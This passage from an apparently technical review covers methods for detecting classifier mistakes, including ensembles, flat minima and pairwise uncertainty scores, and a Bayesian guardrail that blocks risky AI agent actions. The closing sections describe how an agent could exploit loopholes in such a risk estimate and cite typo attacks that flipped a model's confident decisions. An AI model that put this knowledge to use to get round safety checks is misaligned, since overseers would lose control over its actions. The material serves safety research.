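Rabanser and Papernot explain the conflict by whether a method changes the ranking of answers. Methods such as mixup produce a different network, which can rank its answers better or worse. Temperature scaling can reorder answers only when there are at least three classes, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave more room for reordering than CIFAR-10's ten. In the audit of typed decision models, with five options, temperature scaling raised the number of answers accepted at a 99% target from 180 to 277 per 1,000 for one version of Laya but hardly changed it for another (882 and 883).

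### Methods that reorder the answers

Ensembles of separately trained networks have been best at flagging mistakes, both in the sleep study and in Rabanser and Papernot's tests, but they require training and running several networks. They can also prevent mistakes. In the HER2 study, going from one network to five raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.8%, which is about 11 fewer mistakes without anyone reviewing cases.

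Zhu and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They train a single network towards a flat minimum, a setting of the weights around which small changes barely affect the loss. They expected such a network to have a wider gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. In their tests, a combination of two flat-minimum techniques ranked mistakes below correct answers more reliably than the previous best method.

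Confidence scores can also use information inside the network beyond its final probabilities. A feature-based score might compare an answer with the labels of the most similar training cases and lower the confidence when they disagree. Two cases with the same p can then receive different scores. Zhu and colleagues warn that nearest-neighbour comparisons become impractical when inputs are very high-dimensional. Rabanser and Papernot nevertheless conclude that recalibration improves the ranking meaningfully only when it uses such features.

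A learned error predictor, like the second model used earlier to diagnose overlap, must be trained on enough wrong answers. A modern network may classify almost all its training cases correctly, and Zhu and colleagues note that those cases then provide few or no errors for training the predictor.

*A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (Dadalto, Romanelli et al., 2023) avoids this problem by using held-out cases. A few hundred or a few thousand are enough. Its score multiplies the probabilities for each pair of classes and adds up the products, giving more weight to pairs that often occur together in mistakes. If a network often confuses cats with dogs but never cats with trucks, 70% cat and 30% dog scores worse than 70% cat and 30% truck.

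The method accepted the fewest mistakes in 11 of 20 tests when each method's threshold was set to accept 95% of correct answers. Its advantage was limited, since all the methods had similar AUROC. With two classes there is only one pair of classes, so the score is a constant times p(1 − p) and ranks answers exactly as confidence does. A learned predictor for a two-class model therefore needs inputs other than p, such as internal features or the spread of the sampled probabilities.

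### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Chow's rule would average this probability over the posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that the average can be low even when one plausible theory predicts that harm is likely, so they use the plausible theory that gives the highest probability of harm.

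Suppose four theories about the world remain after the system has seen its data.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm under the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm is 0.062, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 0.1 would allow this one. The cautious version ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, theory 3 stays because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, and theory 4 drops out because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest probability of harm among the remaining theories is 0.40, so the guardrail blocks the action.

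Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set at all times. While it is in the set, the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set is at least as high as the true probability. The result requires the true theory to be among the candidates and to have a prior probability above zero, but unlike Learn then Test, it does not require new data to resemble old data.

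One experiment tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where the agent earns rewards but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The system started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards. A 95% guarantee would require α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but also earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. Values in between performed roughly like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment shows no clear advantage over averaging.

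A computer can calculate the posterior exactly for 1,024 hypotheses, but can only approximate it for a large neural network. The guarantee does not cover the approximation error. Bengio and colleagues list this error among the open problems, along with excessive caution and the computation needed to search for a cautious theory.

The main objection is that the networks can still be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. If every sampled network gives an action a low probability of harm, the highest of these probabilities is also low, and the guardrail allows the action. All members of an ensemble tended to become nearly certain on the distant artificial points. An exact posterior over a broad enough set of theories should include some that predict harm in unfamiliar situations, so this objection applies to the approximations a developer would have to use, not to the theorem.

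An agent may also find such cases by searching for them. Bengio and colleagues ask how to prevent an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. Brom's results suggest how easy this can be. An automated search for harmful typos changed the fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests using one typo, and on 77.5% using three. The median confidence in the decisions that changed had been 0.9999 before the typos were added.

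*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) warns that even a well-calibrated classifier gives unreliable probabilities for new kinds of input and for inputs designed to fool it, and recommends a separate filter for such inputs. For an agent, this filter would also block harmless actions that happen to be new, which would add to excessive caution.
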